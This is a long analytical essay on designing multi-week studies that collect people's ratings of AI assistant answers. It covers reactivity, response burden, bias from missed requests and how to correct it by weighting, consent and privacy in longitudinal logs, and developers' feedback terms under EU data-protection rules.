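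People who rate an AI assistant for a month also use it for a month, so their ratings may change because of that use rather than because they are asked repeatedly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, the 981 people in the analysis said whether they would choose an AI for talking about personal issues.

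| Topic | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

On a separate question, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% in the personal group and hardly changed in the non-personal group.

Everyone completed the same surveys at the start, at the end and each week, so the surveys alone cannot explain why the groups changed by such different amounts. The topic of conversation probably mattered. This preference also stayed steady in the non-personal group, which suggests that neither the surveys nor daily chatbot use is enough to change it, unless their effects cancelled out. But the trial can't rule out that the weekly surveys had more effect on people who confided in ChatGPT than on people who asked it for facts.

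The groups also differed at the start. If they were about equally large, random assignment would produce differences this big only about four times in a thousand. The likely reason is that the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Most of the others were left out because they missed tasks or surveys. People who dislike confiding in an AI may have been more likely to drop out when they had to do it every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial preference, but the people who stayed in each group may have differed in other ways too.

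Their shorter experiments avoid much of this problem. They randomly assigned people to a five-minute chat with either an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Both groups answered the same kinds of questions, so the difference must come mainly from the chat.

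Using an assistant can therefore change what people want from it. The effect of rating an assistant is still unknown, because everyone who used the assistant in the 28-day trial also completed surveys, and those surveys did not ask for ratings of individual answers. To isolate that effect, a study needs a comparison group that uses the assistant in the same way without rating it.

van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)*, planned a trial that offers a useful model. For 12 weeks, one group rates its mood and another rates how energetic it feels, so both receive requests but only one has to think about its mood.

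An AI developer could test how repeated rating requests affect people by giving all participants the same assistant and randomly dividing them into three groups. The first group rates the assistant's answers, the second is asked equally often about something unrelated, such as the weather, and the third is asked nothing. After four weeks, all participants compare the same new pairs of answers, and some of the answers are flattering. A difference between the first two groups would show the effect of rating AI, and a difference between the second and third would show the effect of being interrupted. About 175 people in each group would need to finish the study for it to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

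## Burden and missed requests

Answering rating requests is a burden even if it doesn't change people's opinions. The burden is the time it takes to answer, the interruption to whatever the person was doing, and the effort of deciding what to say. A 30-second request is a larger burden for someone in a meeting than for someone waiting for a bus.

Developers are more likely to watch the response rate, because the software already records it. But the rate can stay steady even when participants are unhappy with the schedule. They may keep answering because they want the money or feel obliged to, and save effort by answering carelessly. Stone and colleagues describe a study lasting many months in which some participants said they coped with the burden by responding quickly.

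The research on burden and response rates comes from psychology and health, and nobody seems to have repeated it with ratings of AI answers. The analysis of the 28-day ChatGPT trial left out more than half of the people who enrolled, which hints at how large the losses could be.

### Three requests a day or nine

In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* (2021), Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke randomly assigned 313 students to receive either three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. Every evening, the students rated from 1 to 7 how burdensome the study had been, how much it had interfered with their usual activities, and how much the number of requests had annoyed them.

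| | Three a day | Nine a day |
|---|---|---|
| Daily burden | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Burden, looking back on the week | 2.20 | 2.82 |
| Response rate | 71% | 68% |
| Variance of mood within a person | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Variance of extraversion within a person | 2.01 | 1.94 |

Only the differences in burden were statistically significant. Students who received nine requests a day answered about six of them, compared with two in the other group, and found the study more of a nuisance. When the groups swapped schedules for a second week, burden was again higher with nine requests.

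Average burden was low in both groups, but the scores may understate it. The question about burden came in the last questionnaire of the day, and the researchers had usable answers for only about 72% of the evenings. The scores therefore leave out any evening when someone found the questionnaire too burdensome to answer.

Hasselhorn and colleagues compare their results with two earlier experiments. In one, patients with chronic pain received three, six or 12 requests a day for two weeks. More requests increased the burden but again made no difference to response rates. In the other, by Eisele and colleagues, students received three, six or nine requests a day, and frequency had no effect on burden. However, students who received nine requests a day earned €80, while those who received three earned €40. Eisele and colleagues suspected that the higher pay had offset the extra annoyance, so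 their result doesn't show that frequent requests are harmless when pay stays the same.

A larger experiment also offered more pay to people who got more requests, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Businelle, Hébert and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment*, followed 411 American adults for 28 days. Response rates were 82.4% with two requests a day and 84.5% with four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who got four requests were more likely to say this was too many, but they could earn up to $112 for their answers, twice as much as people who got two.

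The evidence on longer questionnaires is mixed. In the experiment by Eisele and colleagues, 60 questions caused more burden and more missed requests than 30. In an experiment by Hasselhorn and colleagues with 282 students, 82 questions caused no more burden or missed requests than 33. But the mood ratings of students with the longer questionnaire varied less from one occasion to the next. This could be worse than a few missed requests for a developer who wants to know how preferences change with the situation, because the dataset looks complete even though the differences in it have shrunk.

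### Why experiments and meta-analyses differ

*Compliance and Retention With the Experience Sampling Method* (Vachon, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2019) combined 79 studies of severe mental disorders, some of which included healthy participants. The response rate was about one percentage point lower for each additional daily request. Participants still gave more answers in total when they received more requests, an estimated 6.18 a day from eight requests compared with 5.48 from seven.

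The student experiment's result is compatible with the estimate by Vachon and colleagues. Going from three requests to nine adds six, so their estimate predicts a response rate about six points lower. The students' rate was three points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from eight points lower to one point higher. The experiment was too small to distinguish a six-point drop from no drop.

According to *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*, however, the largest general meta-analysis (Wrzus and Neubauer, 2023) found no link between the number of requests and the response rate, but a higher rate in studies that paid participants. The meta-analysis covers 477 articles and 677,536 participants, with an average response rate of 79%.

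Newer meta-analyses cover narrower groups. Henry, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, report average compliance of 74.4% across 119 samples of young people. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* reports an average of 78.6% across 23 studies and finds no robust differences by frequency, study length or number of questions. But it also estimates that compliance in a new study of cancer patients could plausibly fall anywhere from 49% to 93%, so an average near 80% is a poor forecast for any single project.

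Comparisons between studies can hide a real effect because researchers don't choose their schedules at random. In the data from Vachon and colleagues, another €20 of total pay was associated with a response rate about one point higher. If those estimates reflect cause and effect, researchers who paid €20 more for each extra daily request would see no change in the response rate. Comparisons can also exaggerate the effect, for instance if researchers who send many requests tend to study people who find it harder to respond.

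Demanding studies may keep good response rates by recruiting unusually patient people, since someone who would hate ten requests a day is unlikely to join a study that sends ten. An experiment that assigns schedules after people enrol avoids this difference between its groups, but it tests only those who were willing to accept either schedule. Hasselhorn and colleagues, for example, told everyone in advance to expect between three and nine requests a day. Response rates also exclude people who refuse to join. In the studies that Henry and colleagues reviewed, about 29% of the young people invited did not enrol.

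### Fourteen weeks of requests

An average over a whole study can also hide a decline. For *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, Howard and Lamb (2023) sent 196 Canadian students up to 182 surveys about alcohol use and daily life, 13 each weekend, and paid a dollar for each one completed. The response rate was 76.5% overall but fell from 88.9% in the first week to 70% in the last. The share of completed surveys that students submitted without a reminder also fell, from 84% at the start to 67% at the end.

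The decline was uneven. Howard and Lamb sorted the students by how many surveys they completed overall. Completion fell by only 0.3 points a week among the top 56, who answered more than 90%, and by 3.1 among the bottom 29, who answered fewer than half. The sorting itself explains part of this contrast, since students who answered less over time would end up in a lower group. But the 49 students who answered between 50% and 74% overall had started at about 90% and finished at 51%, so a high response rate in the first week didn't mean it would last. The groups didn't differ in personality, mental health, drinking or background.

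This changes whose opinions the data contain. Based on the groups' response rates around week 11, the top 56 students were 29% of the sample but supplied roughly 38% of the answers. A reward model trained on such data would learn more from diligent people over time, and a developer could mistake the change in who answers for a change in what users want.

Students skipped the midday survey most often, and its response rate fell about twice as fast as those of the other surveys. It included a tedious reaction task that took about four minutes. The morning survey had up to 45 questions and the best response rate, so the number of questions can't be the whole explanation. The midday survey also came at a busy time and stayed open for only two hours, compared with four hours for the morning survey, so the task may not be the only cause.

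### Rewards and schedule length

Howard and Lamb also tried surprise $5 bonuses, but response rates didn't visibly jump after either one. The rate was 84.0% before the first bonus and 81.1% after it, and it hardly changed around the second. Everyone still in the study received the bonuses, and response rates were falling by about 1.5 points a week anyway, so the comparison can't show whether the bonuses slowed the decline.

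A randomised trial gives clearer evidence on rewards, though only very small ones. Edney, Goh and colleagues (2023) divided 384 university students in Singapore into four reward groups in *Evaluating the Effects of Rewards and Schedule Length on Response Rates*. Students earned points worth about 12 or 24 US cents per survey, and two groups could also earn a bonus for answering at least half the surveys.

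| Points per survey | Bonus | Most a student could earn | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cents | No | $5.10 | 50.6% |
| 12 cents | Yes | $10.00 | 41.4% |
| 24 cents | No | $10.30 | 43.9% |
| 24 cents | Yes | $15.20 | 50.5% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and the cheapest scheme did as well as the most expensive. This says little about larger payments. The surveys were an optional part of a bigger health study, and a few extra cents may not have been worth anyone's attention. Businelle and colleagues paid much more but varied only the form of payment. Their participants answered about equally often whether they earned a dollar per answer or a sum that depended on the share they completed. Neither experiment compared substantial pay with none. (Whether a payment is fair compensation is a separate question from whether it produces more answers.)

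Edney and colleagues then randomly assigned the students to a 14-day schedule with 42 surveys or a 7-day schedule with 30. They expected the shorter schedule to do better, but its response rate was 38.5%, compared with 48.3% for the longer one. The difference remained significant after they adjusted for earlier response rates. However, the two groups' response rates had already differed by about seven percentage points before the trial. The longer schedule also included four days without surveys and two more reminder messages. The trial is a reason not to assume that a shorter schedule gets a better response, but it doesn't show that adding days helps.

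The response rate rose most, from 26% in the first round to 47% in the second, when the researchers began announcing the surveys by text message as well as by email. They made this change outside the two experiments and didn't randomise it, but the increase suggests that some people hadn't responded because they didn't know the surveys had started.

### When hurried people don't answer

If people skip requests for reasons unrelated to their preferences, the missing ratings make the dataset smaller but leave it representative. Missing ratings bias the data when the same circumstances affect both whether people answer and what they would say. Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, give the example of people who are less likely to respond when their mood is bad, which makes moods look better than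 they are.

Missed requests can affect preference data, as the earlier example of the hurried reader shows. This reader prefers the short answer 80% of the time when in a hurry and 30% otherwise. Suppose they receive 200 rating requests, half of them while hurried, and answer 50% of those and 90% of the rest.

| | Hurried | Not hurried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Requests answered | 50 | 90 | 140 |
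| Choices of the short answer | 40 | 27 | 67 |

The short answer wins 67 of 140 comparisons, or about 48%. If the reader had answered every request, it would have won 110 of 200, or 55%. The missed requests reverse the majority, so a reward model trained without the hurry tag would score the detailed answer higher.

The size of the error follows from a short formula:

error = covariance of response probability and preference / average response rate

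Here the covariance is −0.05, because this reader responds less often in the situation where they like short answers more. Dividing by the average response rate of 0.70 gives −0.07, the difference between 55% and 48%. The number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so sending more of them wouldn't reduce this difference.

A good overall response rate doesn't guarantee that the observed preference is correct either. If the reader answered 70% of requests in both situations, the overall rate would be the same, but the short answer would get the correct 55%. If the reader answered 62% when hurried and 98% otherwise, the short answer would get only 49%, even though the overall rate would be 80%, which many researchers treat as adequate.

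A reward model that receives the hurry tag avoids this problem, because in the ratings it receives, the short answer still wins 80% of the time when the reader is hurried and 30% when they aren't. It just has fewer hurried examples to learn from.

### Weighting by response probability

A developer who wants the overall preference can weight each rating by one divided by the probability that the person would answer in that situation. Each hurried rating counts as 1 / 0.5, or 2, and each unhurried one as 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. The 40 hurried choices of the short answer count as 80 and the 27 unhurried ones as 30. Together they make up 110 of a weighted total of 200, which restores the 55%. In training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each comparison by its weight.

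These probabilities are hard to estimate. To work out that the reader answers half of the requests that arrive when they are hurried, the developer needs to know how many of the missed requests also arrived then. If the hurry tag comes from the reader's own report, a missed request has no tag. The developer must then rely on something the phone records whether or not the reader answers, such as the time of day or a meeting in the calendar. Weights based on these records correct the problem only to the extent that the records indicate hurry.

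Weighting also fails if the people who answer differ from those who don't within the same situation. Suppose half of the reader's hurried moments are mild, with a 70% preference for the short answer and a 75% response rate, and half are frantic, with a 90% preference and a 25% response rate. Hurried moments still average an 80% preference and a 50% response rate. But most of the hurried ratings now come from mild moments, so only 75% of them favor the short answer. Weighting by the hurry tag gives an overall preference of 52.5%, which is closer to the truth than the unweighted figure but still too low.

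Weighting is also less reliable when the probability of a response is low. If the reader answered only five of the 100 hurried requests, each of those ratings would have a weight of 20, so one accidental tap would count as 20 choices. The 95 ratings together would be about as informative as 19 equally weighted ones. If the reader never answered while hurried, there would be no hurried ratings to weight.

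Ratings that arrive only after a second reminder probably resemble the missing ones more than immediate ratings do, so they allow a rough check for bias. If the late ratings favour short answers more strongly, the missing ones may well do so too. The comparison is imperfect, because raters who were in a hurry when first asked may no longer be when they respond to a reminder.

### Ways to ask less

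A developer can also reduce the burden itself, but each way of asking less changes which moments or questions the data cover.

| Method | What it saves | What it does to the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Asking only after an event, such as a chat | Requests at irrelevant moments | Covers only those events, and people who have more of them supply more ratings |
| Asking a random subset of the questions | Time per request | Covers every kind of moment, with fewer answers to each question |
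| Adaptive scheduling | Requests that seem likely to add little | Contains too many of whatever moments the system finds interesting |

Requests that follow an event may be easier to answer. Bouchan and colleagues sent 626 European adults an average of 11.5 requests a day for a week, some at random times and others after a fitness tracker detected 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking or running. Participants answered 66.4% of the requests triggered by events and 61.4% of the random ones. They answered less often in the evening (58.1%) than in the morning (64.3%), and less often at weekends than on weekdays. The difference between triggered and random requests remained after the researchers adjusted for time and day, but it might simply be because someone who has been sitting for 20 minutes is often free to pick up their phone.

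Bouchan and colleagues limited the number of event-triggered requests per day, as an AI developer would probably need to. Such a limit can distort the sample. If someone has ten chats a day and the system asks about the first three, most of the feedback will come from the morning. Giving every chat a 30% chance of a request produces the same average number of requests and covers the whole day.

A developer who wants ratings of six qualities can ask about two of them, chosen at random, in each request. Because the choice is random, which questions are left out doesn't depend on the person's mood or workload. Over 45 requests, each quality gets about 15 ratings, but each of the 15 possible pairs appears only about three times. That is too few to learn whether, for example, this person trusts the AI's answers that they find clear.

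Adaptive scheduling uses a person's earlier answers to decide what to ask next and when. In *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model*, from September 2026, the system picks six of 18 questions about mood and daily life and waits between 30 minutes and 12 hours before the next request. The researchers tested it on existing records from 79 students in the Netherlands, so it never sent anyone a request.

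The system's choice of questions scored 0.832 out of 1 on the researchers' own formula, which mainly rewards questions whose answers were about to change. Six random questions scored 0.580, and the statistical part of the system scored slightly higher without the language model (0.852). The system's timing scored 0.818, compared with 0.780 for always waiting 12 hours. A single expert, who was a co-author, also reviewed 22 cases and preferred the system's output in 15, the untrained language model's output in five, and neither in two. Nothing in the records shows that the labels were hidden from the expert. The test included only cases where the student had answered the following request, so it can't show whether adaptive timing reduces burden or missed requests.

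The system asks again sooner when someone reports feeling depressed or lonely, so bad periods would be overrepresented in the data. An AI developer who asked more often after disappointing chats would skew the data in the same way. Suppose a user is satisfied with 80 of 100 chats, and the system asks about every disappointing chat but only a quarter of the satisfying ones. It collects 20 ratings of each kind, so the user seems satisfied only half the time. This is easier to correct than missed requests, because the developer knows the probability of each request and can count each satisfied rating four times. But if the system never asked about satisfying chats, no weighting could make up for the missing ratings. An adaptive system should therefore give every chat some chance of a request.

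### A time budget for two weeks

The table estimates how much of participants' time a schedule takes. Suppose participants choose between the answer they have just read in a chat and one alternative. Reading a 200-word alternative takes about 50 seconds. With ten seconds to choose and 20 to add four context tags, each rating takes 80 seconds. The table also assumes the response rates from the student experiment, a 25-minute introduction (Businelle and colleagues used a call of 20 to 30 minutes), and ten after-use ratings of a minute each.

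| | Three requests a day | Nine requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in 14 days | 42 | 126 |
| Ratings received | 30 | 86 |
| Time spent rating | 40 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Noticing and ignoring the other requests, at 5 seconds each | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Introduction | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| After-use ratings | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 76 minutes | 153 minutes |

The total leaves out the time lost to interruption. If people need another two minutes to get back to what they were doing after each rating, the first schedule takes up a further hour and the second nearly three. The interruptions then take more time than the ratings, so sending requests at natural breaks could save participants more time than deleting a question or two.

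With an intraclass correlation of .27, the extra 56 ratings would raise the reliability of a person's average from about .92 to .97, a small gain for twice the time. The extra ratings would be more useful to a developer studying an uncommon situation. If a participant is under serious time pressure in one chat out of ten, 30 ratings will include about three from those chats and 86 will include eight or nine, provided the person answers as often under pressure as at other times.

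## Consent, privacy and pay over weeks of data collection

Asking for consent once, at the start, works reasonably well for one-off annotation, because annotators can see what the work involves from a few sample tasks. But people who sign up for two weeks of tagged ratings can't know in advance what data they will provide, since much of it will describe things that haven't happened yet.

### One participant's week

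Suppose that on Sunday, participant 17 signs a consent form allowing a study to record the time, place, task and mood with every rating of an AI answer. The invented log below covers the following week.

| Time | Place | Task | Mood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 8:10 | Train | Summarise a report | Calm | 4 |
| Tuesday 14:20 | Hospital | Explain a test result | Anxious | 2 |
| Wednesday 23:30 | Home | Word a message to partner | Upset | 3 |
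| Thursday 8:12 | Train | Ask manager for Tuesday afternoons off | Anxious | 5 |
| Friday 21:45 | Sister's flat | Find out how to end a joint lease | Upset | 2 |
| Saturday 11:00 | Sister's flat | Request not answered | – | – |

A single row reveals little, because people visit hospitals and write to their partners for many reasons, but together the rows suggest that participant 17 is starting regular treatment and separating from their partner. Both guesses could be wrong (the test result might be a parent's and the lease a friend's), but an employer or insurer might still act on them. On Sunday, neither the participant nor the researchers could have known that the log would contain these details.

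Removing the name doesn't make the log anonymous. The manager knows who asked for Tuesday afternoons off, and if they find Thursday's row in a published dataset, they can use the participant number to find the other five rows.

Longer logs are also easier to match to a person. Suppose a dataset records which of four equally common places each of 1,000 participants was in at various times. Someone who knows where one participant was at one of those times can narrow the dataset to about 250 people. With five known times, each other participant has a (1/4)⁵ chance of matching all of them, or about one in a thousand, so on average only one other person fits. With ten, the chance is about one in a million. Real people's movements are more alike than this, since most people are at home at night, so a match would take more known times.

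Participants may also underestimate what software can infer from such data. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), an app showed people what a language model had inferred from the data on their phones, then asked whether the inferences were accurate and whether they would reconsider giving apps access. After three days, a rating study could similarly show participants the inferences from their own logs and ask whether they want to continue, so that they decide based on a real log rather than a description of one.

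### Asking once, asking again or asking each time

Researchers can ask for broad consent once, at the start, to use the data for a general purpose. They can use dynamic consent, which participants give in stages and can revise. They can also ask for consent for each event after collecting the data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators. Its draft guidelines on scientific research (EDPB, 2026) accept both broad and dynamic consent, even for sensitive data. According to the EDPB's summary, broad consent suits research whose purposes are not fully known at the start, but researchers must add safeguards to make up for the vagueness. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* gives independent oversight and continuing transparency as examples. With dynamic consent, researchers ask participants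 separately about each project once its purpose is clear.

| Consent | What participant 17 can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Accept or refuse the whole study on Sunday | Nobody can foresee Tuesday |
| Dynamic | Turn off place tags on Tuesday evening, or refuse a new use of the data later | The participant has to notice the problem and remember the setting |
| For each event | Keep the hospital row private after seeing it | Frequent questions, each about one row |

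Asking for consent at each event spares participants from having to predict what the study will record, but it doesn't address what the records reveal when combined. Participant 17 might approve all six rows one at a time because each looks harmless, and still object to what they show together. A weekly review of the whole log, with the option to delete rows before the researchers receive them, would address this better.

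With data donation, people decide even later whether to share their data. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), researchers built a tool that let people upload their existing ChatGPT or Claude histories and get an analysis of their own use. Donors can know exactly what they are sharing. But chat histories contain no ratings made in the moment or tags for mood or hurry, so donation can't replace experience sampling.

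### How BITE asks for browsing history

BITE, the browser extension that asks people to rate a chat again when a related email arrives, requests consent to share browsing data separately for each event. It records the websites a participant visits, with times and page titles, in the participant's own browser. With the second rating request, it shows the period between the chat and the email and asks whether the participant will share their browsing from that period, limited to sites relevant to the event. Participants can also pause data collection and choose websites for the extension to ignore.

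If participant 17 opened an email from the landlord on Sunday, BITE would request the browsing history since Friday's chat about the lease. That period would not include Tuesday's hospital pages. If the participant refused, the researchers would lose the browsing history but not the rating, because BITE requests the two separately.

Most of the eight participants were comfortable with this procedure, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude that people were more willing to share when they understood the purpose and scope of the request. Their study can't establish this, because it had no comparison group that gave consent in a different way, and the paper doesn't report how often participants agreed or refused.

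The careful procedure also covers only the browsing history. Participants agreed to having their chats logged once, during a video call at the start, though the chats are probably more revealing than the browsing history. The researchers used a language model with 70 billion parameters to sort chats by topic and summarise browsing. They describe it both as on-device and as running in the backend. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of this size needs about 35 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have, so it probably ran on the researchers' own machines. If so, the text of the chats left participants' computers. The paper doesn't make clear whether any browsing history also left before the participant had agreed to share it.

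### Refusals and the burden of consent

Every consent question adds to the burden on participants, which developers try to keep low. The added burden was small in BITE, where participants gave second ratings 71 times in all, about nine each over two weeks. At 15 seconds per question, the consent requests took each participant a little over two minutes. If a study asked about every rating on the nine-a-day schedule, with 86 ratings in two weeks, consent would add more than 20 minutes. People who answer the same question 86 times may also stop reading it, and their agreement would then mean little.

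Refusals, like missed requests, can make the data unrepresentative. Suppose a participant has 80 routine chats and 20 personal ones, and shares 90% of the routine chats but only 40% of the personal ones. The dataset then contains 72 routine chats and eight personal ones, so the share of personal chats falls from 20% to 10%. Weighting can correct the proportions, but only if the participant has agreed to let researchers keep a rough label, such as "personal", for each refused chat.

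Broad consent, though, moves selective refusals to the start of the study, where researchers can't see them. *LLMs as Oracles* notes that social stigma discourages people from letting researchers study their chats. Someone worried about this might join if they could withhold 20 of their 100 chats, but refuse to sign a broad form, and the study would then lose all 100. No study appears to have tested whether letting people withhold chats brings in enough participants to make up for the chats they withhold.

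A reasonable compromise is to ask participants at the start which kinds of data they want to decide about each time. Participant 17 might give standing permission for task and time-pressure tags but ask to approve every place tag. Participants would then face fewer questions, and researchers would not have to guess what is sensitive.

### Tags that describe other people

Participant 17's log also contains information about a partner, a sister and a manager, none of whom signed a consent form. BITE raises the same problem because it reads emails that participants open in Gmail, many of which other people wrote.

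Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 account of privacy, helps explain what is wrong here. According to Nissenbaum, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the setting it comes from, not that it is kept secret. Whether a flow fits depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. A doctor can pass a patient's diagnosis to another doctor without breaching privacy, but sending it to the patient's employer breaks the norms under which the patient revealed it.

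Suppose participant 17's sister says in confidence that she is ill, and the participant tags the next rating "worried about my sister's illness". The tag gives an AI company information about the sister, which may help train a product. Participant 17's consent can't change the terms on which she shared the news, however often the study asks for it.

The simplest remedy is to record the effect on the participant but not the cause. The tag "worried" is enough for a reward model to learn that this person wants gentler answers when worried. The developer can't then learn how answers should differ between family worries and work worries, but that would take a great many ratings anyway. Free-text comments need more care than fixed tags because people naturally mention others when they explain themselves.

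### What a thumbs-up hands over

Developers that collect ratings through their own apps already have terms for feedback. These are the main rules for personal accounts, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Company | When it may train on ordinary chats | What happens when a user gives feedback |
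|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | If the user allows it, with exceptions such as chats flagged for safety review | It stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | It may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out |
| Google | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, it still collects the last 24 hours of chats and may use them to develop its AI |

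In each case, someone who rates one answer shares much more than the rating. Google's rule matters most for repeated feedback. When a person has turned off "Keep Activity", each piece of feedback they send gives Google 24 hours of their chats. If they sent feedback at the same time every day for two weeks, Google would receive all their chats from those two weeks.

Anthropic has separate terms for people who take part in its research studies, surveys and interviews, and these are closer to what an experience-sampling study would need. The company promises not to combine ordinary feedback ratings with the user's other conversations, but it says it may combine study participants' responses with other account data for aggregated analysis, use them to improve its models, and share them with outside researchers or journalists. A participant who knows only the rules for the feedback button could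 easily expect more protection than the study terms provide.

Terms also change after people accept them. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies from 11 companies and found 3,463 edited sentences between consecutive versions, or roughly 55 per update. Many edits are trivial, but Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced the choice to allow training on chats and extended storage from 30 days to five years for people who allow it. Terms that are unlikely to change much during a two-week study may well change during the five years a company keeps the data.

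### European rules in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. It has stricter rules for sensitive data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, for which a study would normally need explicit consent. A single "tired" tag is probably not health data, but a month of tags recording low moods and hospital visits could well be.

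Companies can rely on a legitimate interest, rather than consent, as their legal basis for using personal data, but they must weigh that interest against those of the people concerned. Google, for example, relies on legitimate interest when it uses chats to improve its models, but on consent when it uses audio recordings.

The Digital Omnibus, a proposed reform, would make it easier to rely on legitimate interest for AI. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states' governments agreed on their version on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88bis would state explicitly that companies may process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI, on the basis of a legitimate interest. In *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, Max Schrems calls this "a digital expropriation of Europeans".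 The proposed text keeps the existing right to object, which noyb does not consider a real safeguard.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. The Council has already changed its position once. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a draft in which the governments opposed such an article.

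The reform might make little difference to mood tags in any case. The European Commission's original proposal, which the Council of European Dentists quotes in CED (2026), includes an exception for sensitive data in AI training, but companies must take measures to avoid collecting such data and, in general, remove any they find. The exception seems to be meant for sensitive details that end up in a large dataset by accident, whereas a study that asks people about their mood five times a day collects them deliberately. The final rule may differ, since the EU Council's version also has provisions on sensitive data in AI training, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). White also reports that the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. Replacing participant 17's name with a number would therefore not exempt the log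 from the GDPR while someone could reasonably link it back to them.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on research also apply to commercial companies, but only if their work qualifies as scientific under six factors, including method, verifiability and independence. A published study of how preferences vary might qualify, but routine collection of ratings to improve a product might not, in which case the company could not rely on the guidelines' flexible approach to consent.

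### Withdrawing before and after training

Suppose participant 17 leaves the study and wants their log deleted. If training hasn't started and the developer can still find the rows, it can easily delete them, along with any copies that contractors hold.

After training, how a participant's influence can be removed depends on the model. A personal reward model fitted only to that participant's choices can be deleted. A shared reward model is influenced slightly by everyone. Suppose 100 people gave 20 ratings each, and the short answer won 1,100 of the 2,000 comparisons, including 18 of this participant's 20. The best-fitting reward difference is 0.20 with the participant's ratings and 0.19 without them. Retraining the reward model would remove the influence, and wouldn't cost much for a dataset of this size. But the assistant that learned from the old reward model would still be influenced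 by the ratings, and retraining an assistant is far more expensive.

Companies therefore tend to apply withdrawal only to the future. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when users turn off training, the company leaves their stored chats out of later training runs, but the data stay in runs already under way and in finished models. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

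The GDPR treats withdrawal in broadly the same way. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, although people can ask the company to erase their data if it has no other legal basis for keeping them. The right to erasure also has exceptions for research. Regulators have stronger powers when a company never had the right to use the data. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a law firm's summary of an EDPB opinion, lists remedies ranging from fines and partial erasure to deletion of the whole dataset or the model, depending on what is proportionate and whether the company could retrain.

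A consent form should describe these stages instead of promising that participants can withdraw "at any time". It could say that participants can delete any rating until a stated date, and that the developer will leave deleted ratings out of every later reward model but won't retrain an assistant already in use. Waiting a month after the study ends before starting training would give participants time to see the whole log and change their minds.

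### What each protection removes

Technical measures can reduce the harm if consent turns out to be poorly informed, but each removes information that some part of the analysis needs.

| Protection | What it prevents | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Storing data on the participant's device | Leaks and misuse of anything the participant hasn't shared | The context of unshared moments, including missed requests |
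| Coarser tags, such as "out" for "hospital" | Some sensitive inferences | Any difference in preferences between a hospital and a café |
| Aggregation across people | Reading one person's log | The individual choices that a reward model learns from |
| Cutting the link between a person's ratings | Following one person through the data | The separation of trait from state, tests on new people, and deletion on request |

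Coarser tags protect people less in long studies than in short ones. If the earlier dataset of 1,000 people recorded only "home" or "out", each equally common, someone who knew a person's whereabouts at five times would find about 31 other people who matched, instead of one. With ten known times, they would again find only one. Halving the detail in each tag therefore only doubles the number of observations an intruder needs, and a study that runs for weeks provides them. Coarse tags still help because the log would show "out" rather than "hospital", even for someone who was correctly identified.

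In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used AI to summarise a million conversations with Claude into general patterns of use, without human reviewers reading the raw conversations. A developer could use such summaries to learn what share of chats is personal, which would help to weight a selective sample, but couldn't train a reward model on them.

Cutting the link between a person's ratings is the hardest protection to reconcile with experience sampling. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats. This is sensible for a feedback button, but it would prevent researchers from telling which ratings came from the same person. A study that needs the link can replace names with random codes and have someone outside the research team keep the list that matches them. Participants can still find and delete their own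 ratings, and analysts see codes instead of names.

### Pay and the pressure to finish

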